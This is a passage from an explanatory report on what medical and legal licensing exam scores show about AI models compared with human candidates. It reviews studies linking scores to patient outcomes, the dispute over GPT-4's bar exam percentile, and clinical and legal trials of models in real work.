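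Higher scores on certification exams are also associated with better patient outcomes. Doctors take the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam after residency and don't need it for a licence. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had an 8% lower risk of dying within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*. The analysis accounted for fixed differences between hospitals, as AAHPM's *In Other News* explains, so the result isn't simply due to high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals.

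Some studies have looked at discipline instead of deaths. Monica Cuddy and colleagues reported in *Academic Medicine* in 2017 that doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on Step 2 had roughly 25% lower odds of a sanction from a medical board. The evidence for lawyers is weaker. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), Kyle Rozema studied four states that until the 1980s had let some law graduates practise without taking the bar exam. These lawyers received public sanctions at about the same rate as lawyers who had passed it for the first ten years of their careers, and only modest differences appeared after that.

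### Criticism of the Pennsylvania studies

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) spent nearly 45 minutes on the faults of Norcini's Pennsylvania paper and complained that people on social media were praising it uncritically. Some weaknesses are obvious. NBME researchers worked on both studies, and the NBME co-sponsors the exam. Both studies also used the same hospital records, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Abulela and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor had been in practice or how well staffed each hospital was.

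Another of their results suggests caution about cause and effect. Patients of doctors who had gone to medical school abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a bigger gap than the one for a full standard deviation on the exam. This doesn't show that foreign medical schools are better, because foreign graduates who get American hospital posts are a highly selected group. Some kind of selection could also explain part of the link between exam scores and patient deaths.

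Doctors who never passed the exam don't appear in the data, because they never got a licence. Abulela and colleagues argue that leaving out the lowest scorers makes the link between scores and care look weaker than it is. That is plausible, but this omission also means that nobody has compared doctors who passed with doctors who failed. The studies support the claim that higher scores go with slightly better care, but they give no direct evidence that the pass mark is in the right place.

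Exam scores also correlate very weakly with supervisors' ratings of young doctors. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reviews a national study of emergency medicine in which Step 2 scores correlated at only 0.02 to 0.12 with these ratings. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation. The correlations were lowest for professionalism and communication, which a written exam barely covers. But the ratings may be a worse measure than the scores. Gray and colleagues found that exam scores were associated with patient outcomes, while comparable ratings were not.

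### What examiners can take for granted

Links this modest would not justify a licence by themselves, and medical boards also require years of supervised work in residency. Supervisors' ratings from those years may predict little, but supervisors also correct mistakes as they happen and can hold back or remove a dangerous trainee.

Examiners also rely on abilities that they never test because practically every candidate has them. A doctor who can work out from a written case which artery was blocked can also recognise the patient the next morning, remember what her daughter said an hour ago, and get help when something looks wrong.

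For a model, none of this follows from a pass. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes some examples. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked GPT-4, which had recently passed the bar exam, how to stack a marshmallow, a toothpick, a bowl of pudding and a full glass of water. GPT-4 suggested resting the glass on the marshmallow. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3 with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In an earlier version of the story, the model had seemed able to work out what a person who read the label would believe. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, the model got the person's beliefs wrong.

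These models are long out of date, so the examples don't show what current models get wrong, but the reasoning behind the examples still holds. Almost everyone who passes the bar exam knows that a marshmallow can't support a glass of water, so examiners can safely infer that knowledge from a passing score. A model's passing score doesn't support the same inference, so someone has to test its exam performance and its everyday knowledge separately.

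The link between scores and patient outcomes may not hold for models either. In people, scores could predict good care partly because they reflect a trait such as diligence. A diligent student learns more for the exam and is later more likely to check a test result before going home. A model's score results from its training data and methods, and doesn't show whether the model will check the test result.

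### The same four steps for a model

A model's multiple-choice answers are as easy to score as a person's. García-Hidalgo and colleagues consider the scoring step supported, since it only checks whether the chosen option matches the official key. Essays are harder to score, as the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam score shows.

Leading models also generalise well to new questions, and did about as well on a new Japanese exam as on an old one. But the same model can be tested in many different set-ups, unlike a person, who sits the exam once. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice bar questions with two kinds of prompt. It scored 70.9% when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and a detailed answer format. Among people who pass the bar, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

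This problem seems to have shrunk. On the Spanish exams of January 2026, asking newer models to answer as an expert changed their scores by an average of 0.4 points and at most 0.9. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Martínez changed much more about the prompt. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also ran each set-up only once, so they couldn't measure how much answers vary between runs.

The weak step is extrapolating from exam scores to professional performance. Nobody has tested whether models' exam scores predict patient outcomes, as Norcini did for doctors. Doing so would be difficult because the best models now have nearly the same scores, so the scores can't predict which model's patients will do better. Researchers can test models directly on professional tasks and in trials with real users, but the exam score adds little to those results. García-Hidalgo and colleagues describe the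 clinical competence of the models in their study as untested and conclude that their results do not validate any clinical decision.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the same pass can count for a lot in one case and almost nothing in another. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that 90% of the people who reach the exam are competent, since medical school has already filtered out most of the others. Competent people pass 97% of the time, and the rest pass 40% of the time. The probability that someone who passes is competent is

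(0.90 × 0.97) / (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.873 / 0.913 = 96%

Now take a model that might be used for a doctor's work. We know less about it, so we start at 50%. Competent models pass 99% of the time, but models that would be unsafe with patients have also read the textbooks, and they pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability is

(0.50 × 0.99) / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.495 / 0.970 = 51%

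| | Before the exam | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 96% | 31% |
| Model | 50% | 51% | 17% |

A pass raises the probability of competence less for a model than for a person because competent and incompetent models pass at nearly the same rate. A pass multiplies the odds of competence by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 97 to 40, or about 2.4, for people and 99 to 95, or about 1.04, for models. The different starting points aren't the reason, since a pass would raise a model that also started at 90% only to 90.4%.

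The last column shows that the exam could still be useful for rejecting models. If almost every model passes, one that fails is probably missing something basic.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 95% figure, which was bound to change over time. In 2022 hardly any model could pass, competent or not, so a pass would have been informative. We learn less about models from the exam now because nearly all the good ones pass it.

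### Four Spanish exams

Comparing which questions models and people get wrong is one way to check whether a score means the same for both. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did this with the exams that Spain uses to allocate specialist training places in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. These exams rank candidates rather than license them, so they need harder questions than a pass-or-fail exam would. For the medical exam held in January 2025, 13,711 people competed for 9,007 places, and the exam made up 90% of the final grade, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*.

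The researchers used all 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams. They tested three Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, each with two prompts, for 12 set-ups in total. GPT-5.2 did best, with 94.8% overall and 202 of 203 questions right in medicine. The average candidate got 65% in medicine, 61% in pharmacy and 56% in nursing.

For each question, they then compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 set-ups that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 would mean no relationship. Using a different method, Yaneva and colleagues had found correlations of 0.03 to 0.23 for ChatGPT on the USMLE.

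A correlation of 0.40 does not by itself show that the models work quite differently from people, because near-perfect scores would lower it in any case. All 12 set-ups were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, so those questions are tied for the models, even though they include 147 that fewer than half of the candidates got right. A class of brilliant students would also have a low correlation with an ordinary class, because the brilliant students would give hardly any wrong answers to compare.

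The researchers therefore simulated models that differ from people only in being better by the same amount on every question. They measured this advantage in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. If the advantage is 3, a model has a 95% chance on a question that half of all candidates get right, and an 83% chance on one that a fifth get right. So even much stronger students should lose a few points on the hardest questions.

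With the advantage set to match the real models' average score, the simulated correlation was 0.63 (between 0.59 and 0.66 in 95% of runs). So the ceiling explains much, but not all, of the gap between 0.40 and 1. The simulation also produced about 51 questions that most candidates missed and all 12 set-ups got right, about a third of the real number.

Some questions are hard for people but easy for models, probably because they depend on rarely used details that a student may have read once and a model many times. There could still be a single scale of difficulty, since the result rules out only one on which the models' advantage is equal everywhere. The measurements are also coarse and come from 12 closely related set-ups. Being good at different questions from people isn't a defect, but an examiner can't assume that a model has the same strengths and weaknesses as a person with the same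 score.

Two other results make the models look less strange. On every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the set-ups were also right. That slightly eases the concern about gaps in basic knowledge, but the simulation produced the same result, so it may only reflect high scores. When the models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most common wrong answer 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as candidates did.

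García-Hidalgo and colleagues also looked for the format cues that seem to have helped models with the Glianorex questions. They built a simple program that used only surface features, such as the length and position of the options. It got 34.4% right, against 25% for guessing. Always choosing the longest option did just as well. If the models had relied on such cues, they should have done much better on the questions that the program answered correctly. They scored 93.2% on those and 91.7% on the rest, and this small difference disappeared after adjustment for how hard the questions were for people. There was no clear sign that surface cues explained the models' success. However, a program with 11 features can't detect subtler cues, and this one was not designed to detect earlier exposure to the questions.

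### Where GPT-4 ranked among bar candidates

A rank compares the model with people, so it looks easier to interpret than a raw score. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where that figure came from.

OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the ranking. Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues from the legal technology company Casetext, who had run the test, mentioned the ranking in a footnote to their draft paper. They had used a percentile chart from a recent exam. The national examiners publish no such charts, and the best-known ones come from Illinois, which used to hold a similar exam each February and July.

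A score's percentile depends heavily on which month's test-takers it is compared with. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. A score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's, is at the 90th percentile on the February chart and the 70th on the July chart.

July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Their average score is about 287.6 out of 400, and Martínez's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 35. With OpenAI's figure of 298 for GPT-4, and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution,

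z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30

which is the 62nd percentile. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out gives GPT-4's rank among people who pass:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

(Martínez's abstract says the 48th percentile, but the results section has the 45th.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
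| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last column also shows how a strong multiple-choice result hid much weaker writing. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, reported the score in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* as 75% "on the bar exam" and ranked that in the 90th percentile, but 75% was the multiple-choice result.

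Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but had more doubts about the essay score. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed rubric, and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree. Two of the original paper's authors marked GPT-4's essays themselves, knowing that it had written them, and compared them with sample answers that a state had published as good. Nobody knows what marks those sample answers had received. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half of the exam.

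In May 2023, Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and called their 90th-percentile estimate conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which is thought to have harmed law students' learning. In the final version of their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues report that they debated each essay mark and leaned towards strictness. Other lawyers who read samples gave the same marks or higher ones.

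Their reply is reasonable about the essays but doesn't address the main objection, that February candidates are weaker than the people most readers had in mind. "Better than 90% of February candidates" may well be true, but most people understood the claim as "better than 90% of future lawyers", and the 62nd percentile is the better estimate for that comparison.

Neither side's argument changes the fact that GPT-4 passed. It scored 27 or 28 points above the most common pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have fallen below that mark. Percentiles above the pass mark also mean less on this exam than on most. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association (*Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*) that candidates may have better uses for their time than aiming for more than a pass. Their scores, unlike a model's,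 may therefore reflect what they needed rather than what they could do.

### The case for taking the scores seriously

Exam scores do give some information about models. No More Marking comes close to denying this, arguing that we learn nothing useful from models passing exams until we know how they pass. That worry was fair when models might have been reciting leaked answers, but it is much less convincing now that they score in the mid-nineties on new exams.

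The invented example can be turned around to show this. Suppose the question is whether a model knows the standard medicine that the exam covers, not whether it would be safe with patients. Models with that knowledge pass 99% of the time, and models without it perhaps 5% of the time. Starting from 50%, a pass now raises the probability to

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.025) = 95%

A model that passes a licensing exam has passed the same test as a person who does. Its score is strong evidence that it can answer the kinds of questions the exam asks, but almost no evidence that it is ready to practise. People who call exam scores meaningless and people who say models are ready to practise often both ignore this difference.

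Some parts of the exams also come closer to real work. In the bar exam's practical tasks, candidates must rely on invented law supplied by the examiners, even where it contradicts real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to have trouble setting aside what it had learned, but it mostly avoided citing law from outside the supplied materials. They gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6 for these tasks, where 4 is generally a pass.

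Others blame the exams instead. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported GPT-4's result under a headline that ended "Maybe This Will Finally Kill The Bar Exam". If a program that nobody would trust alone with a client can pass, the exam may have been testing the wrong things. Martínez also questions what the exam shows about people. The Uniform Bar Exam tests general rules that may not match the law of the state where a candidate will practise, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's work.

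Those are good criticisms, but they were just as good before any model passed. An exam for people has to separate competent people from incompetent ones, and a model's score has no bearing on whether it does. The relevant evidence is the research on patients and discipline, which is moderately favourable for medicine and weak for law. García-Hidalgo and colleagues say that their results don't invalidate the Spanish exams for candidates. They also point out that their study didn't test whether exams with more images or practical stations would work better.

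A stronger argument for changing the exams is that models alter the job. If lawyers and doctors can look up any rule or drug interaction in seconds, memory matters less, and checking a model's answer matters more. The examiners' surveys of practice should eventually bring this shift into the exams, though it could be slow because the surveys are five to ten years apart.

### Licensing an AI system

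Some lawmakers have started to treat AI systems as possible practitioners, and exams have so far played little part. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US House in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorises it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it under the rules for medical devices. The bill doesn't require an exam. The FDA normally asks whether a device is safe and effective for a stated use, so its review would directly address the extrapolation step.

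In January 2026 Utah announced a narrower arrangement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class without them. No More Marking recommends a similar probationary period on the job for AI in general. Such a trial avoids most of the problems with extrapolation, because the test and the work are the same. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Even if none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1 in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level.

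A regulator could add an exam as an inexpensive screening test for models, since a fail would be informative even if a pass is not. A doctor's licence belongs to one person, who changes slowly and can lose it, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and a new prompt or search tool can change how the same model behaves. A model's licence would therefore probably have to name a version, a set-up and a range of tasks, and require new tests after any substantial change. A doctor with a dangerous misconception harms only their own patients, while a model would repeat the error everywhere it was in use.

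## How exam scores compare with performance in professional work

### What an exam question supplies

In the question about the woman with the torn heart muscle, candidates get her pulse, her blood pressure and a description of her murmur in standard terms, including the fact that it is new. Other people have already gathered these findings, and the question writer has left out nearly everything else in her records. A doctor called to her bed at night would find a breathless patient and have to decide what to ask, examine and look up.

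The examiners have also chosen the question. Asking which artery is blocked is a good test of anatomy, but her doctors would have to realise that they had more urgent decisions to make, such as whether to scan her heart and how soon a surgeon should see her. An exam item also has a known answer, printed among the options. On a ward, doctors may not learn for weeks whether they were right, and sometimes they never find out.

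### Interviewing a simulated patient

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT-MD, a test in which models must gather the facts of a case themselves. It turns a written case into a conversation. One language model plays the patient and answers questions in everyday language. The model under test plays the doctor, asking questions until it is confident and then giving a diagnosis. A third model compares the diagnosis with the right answer, and medical experts check a sample of the conversations.

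Of the 2,000 cases, 1,800 came from MedQA, so most of them covered the medicine tested on the licensing exam. Johri told Harvard Catalyst, in *How good are AI clinicians at medical conversations*, that exam-style cases often contain medical terms and buzzwords that make the diagnosis easier. Patients describing their symptoms would not use a term such as "holosystolic murmur."

| Model | Written case, four options | Conversation, four options | Written case, no options | Conversation, no options |
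|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4's score fell 55.6 points from the first column to the last. Removing the options accounts for 33 to 36 of those points, depending on which change is made first, and the conversation accounts for the other 19 to 22.

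The researchers also had a model rewrite each finished conversation as a single paragraph, which GPT-4 used to make the diagnosis. With the options shown, its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. The paragraph contained only what the simulated patient had revealed, so GPT-4 had lost about four points because it had trouble combining facts from several replies. It probably lost the other 15 because it never obtained some of the facts. Its questions did help, since it scored 52.0% when it had to rely on the patient's opening description alone.

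These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the comparison doesn't include doctors, who would also lose points without the answer options. Researchers repeated the method with neurosurgery board questions in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* and again found lower accuracy in conversation. They point out that having to gather information makes diagnosis harder for people too.

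### Doctors and models on the same written cases

Newer models often beat doctors when both give free-text answers to written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases that Kenyan nurses wrote about problems in their own clinics. Kenyan doctors and five models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote advice for the nurse. Six experienced family physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

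The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the 11 measures. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models 4.25 to 4.72. For not omitting critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. The reviewers also thought the models' advice was less likely to cause harm.

This is a strong result, especially because the models had presumably learned much less about Kenyan clinics than about American hospitals. But more than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each case. A model can produce a long, complete answer in seconds, which helps on measures such as whether an answer omits something. In a clinic, the nurse could also have asked the doctor a follow-up question.

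American doctors also did worse than a model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, on cases from earlier trials in which doctors had worked with either GPT-4 or their usual reference sources. One of these trials, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had randomly assigned 92 practising doctors to the two groups. Its five cases came from real patients and tested decisions about what to do next. Six other cases, all unpublished, required a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

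| Median score | Deciding what to do (5 cases) | Diagnosis (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Doctors with usual sources | 34% | 74% |

Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who were using it. The doctors probably didn't always ask GPT-4 the right question, or didn't believe its answer.

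The gaps are uncertain because there were so few cases. On diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for o1-preview's lead over unaided doctors runs from almost zero to 41 points. The interval for its lead on deciding what to do is well above zero, at 32 to 66 points. One group of doctors graded o1-preview's answers and another graded the earlier ones, though both used the same marking scheme.

### Members of the public with a model

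Patients also consult models directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, run between August and October 2024. Participants read scenarios describing an illness as if it were their own. They named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

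Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which means it named one in nearly half of the cases. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, and the control group did so about as often as they did.

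In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, far below their performance alone. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people added more symptoms later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many people did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were right. People had to decide which suggestions to take seriously, such as whether a headache came from stress, a migraine or bleeding around the brain.

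The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not really ill, and people who are afraid might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The models are also more than two years old. Since then, people will have learned to use them better, and developers can train models to ask more questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would benefit.

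Their study also casts doubt on tests like CRAFT-MD. When they replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did. Running thousands of conversations between two models costs little, but these conversations seem to miss much of what goes wrong with human users.

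### Emergency records and patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on emergency department records from a Boston hospital. They picked patients at random and gave the model and two senior doctors the same text at three stages, from the first assessment to admission. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses and mostly could not tell which came from the model.

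*Science* published the final version, with 76 patients, in April 2026. Epocrates reports that at the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. In the earlier version, which had 79 patients, the gap narrowed as more information arrived, and by admission the model scored 79.7% and the better doctor 75.9%.

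According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the main lesson was that the model can handle messy real-world data. The records were messier than an exam question, and the model had no answer options to choose from. But nurses and doctors had already examined the patients and recorded their findings, and the researchers had already decided that the task was to give a diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge in their paper that emergency doctors are often more concerned with how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next.

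In a later study in Boston, a model interviewed patients itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic, while a doctor watched in case of danger. The doctors never had to stop a conversation.

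Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know the source compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

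The clinicians could read AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and they could also examine the patient, so the study isn't quite a direct comparison between a model and a doctor. With only 100 patients, it could have missed moderate differences in quality. It excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients had to have a computer and speak English as their main language.

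Still, AMIE did much better with real patients than Bean's results would suggest. It used a newer model, and it also led the conversation. It tracked what information was missing, asked for it, and then summarised the case so the patient could correct mistakes. In Bean's study, users had to decide for themselves what to mention, which may explain much of the information lost there.

Models have a more persistent weakness in controlling costs, which exams barely test. An exam candidate picks one test from a list and pays nothing for it, while a doctor can order every test on the list at someone else's expense. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by doctors. Peter Brodeur told eWeek, for *OpenAI's o1 Shows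 Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model could also get the diagnosis right but suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

The largest trials in working clinics come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red alert stays on screen until the officer acknowledges it.

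In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says an AI tool's check of her work led her to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a whoosh and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She thinks she would otherwise have sent the baby home.

Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool together. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. Independent doctors reviewed notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. It prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, so the share of visits with a diagnostic error in the other group must have been about

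1 / (18.1 × 0.16) = 35%

The same calculation for treatment, with one error prevented per 13.9 visits, gives about 55%. The officers therefore had plenty of room to improve, but more highly trained staff at other clinics may have less.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

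| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, for example, saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

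The tool improved the officers' notes. The odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may not reflect better care.

Two things help explain why patients didn't clearly benefit. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Officers also often disregarded good advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice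 was unjustified in 716 cases.

The trial compared officers alone with officers who had the model, but had no group treated by the model alone. The closest evidence on how models alone compare with clinicians is Mwaniki's set of written Kenyan cases, where newer models clearly outperformed doctors. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can give better advice than a clinician but still have little effect on patients, because clinicians take only some of the advice and most patients get better anyway.

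### Finding and checking the law

Candidates can pass the bar exam without ever finding a case, which is part of a lawyer's job. The multiple-choice questions don't require sources, and the examiners supply the statutes and cases for the practical tasks. A model that often invents precedents would therefore rarely lose points for it.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025), Stanford researchers led by Varun Magesh put about 200 research questions to commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, even though the companies had advertised database search as a remedy for hallucination.

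An exam averages mistakes, but legal work accumulates them. If a memo depends on five such answers, each with a 17% chance of a hallucination, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%

A lawyer therefore has to check every answer, which takes up some of the time the tool saved.

The Stanford tests date from 2024, and later results are better. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of practising lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal research products. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The questions were self-contained, so somebody had already worked out what the client needed to know.

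Results from controlled experiments with law students have also become more favourable. In 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made students much faster at legal tasks but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a similar experiment with o1-preview and Vincent AI, a product that searches legal sources. Students did six tasks, some with one of the tools and some with neither.

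Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but also some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI had about as much invented material as work done without AI. The experiment did not test either tool alone, and the students had no real clients. Still, the benefit of combining a person with a model was larger than in the medical studies, perhaps because a student can edit the model's draft, whereas a doctor mostly has to choose between two opinions.

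Some important legal skills have hardly any tests. Reiter's *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* cites a review of AI in law by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that the abilities that could most affect legal work are also the hardest to measure. A good lawyer may persuade a client to settle a case the client could have won, which is a skill that can't be graded against an answer key.

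### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents (models that can use a computer and take many steps by themselves) on 240 real freelance projects. The projects include animations, architectural plans and data analysis, and took professionals nearly 29 hours on average. For each one, the agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and count how often a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

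The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025. By then, GPT-5 could score 96% on a new Japanese medical licensing exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models passed licensing exams years before they could do much of this work, but they have since improved at it quickly.

The projects don't include medicine or law, and most don't require a licence. As in an exam, the task is already defined, because the client has written the brief. But the score depends on things that an exam doesn't test. An agent has to plan many steps and notice its own mistakes, and one corrupted file or missing page can spoil an otherwise good product.

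### Whether exam scores predict the rest

Trials are so slow that GPT-4o was already two years old when Agweyu and colleagues published their results in 2026. Hospitals and law firms would save a lot of time if a model's exam score predicted how useful it would be at work.

There is good evidence that scores on different benchmarks rise together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU with its medical and bar exam questions. They gave each model m a single capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the formula

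score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

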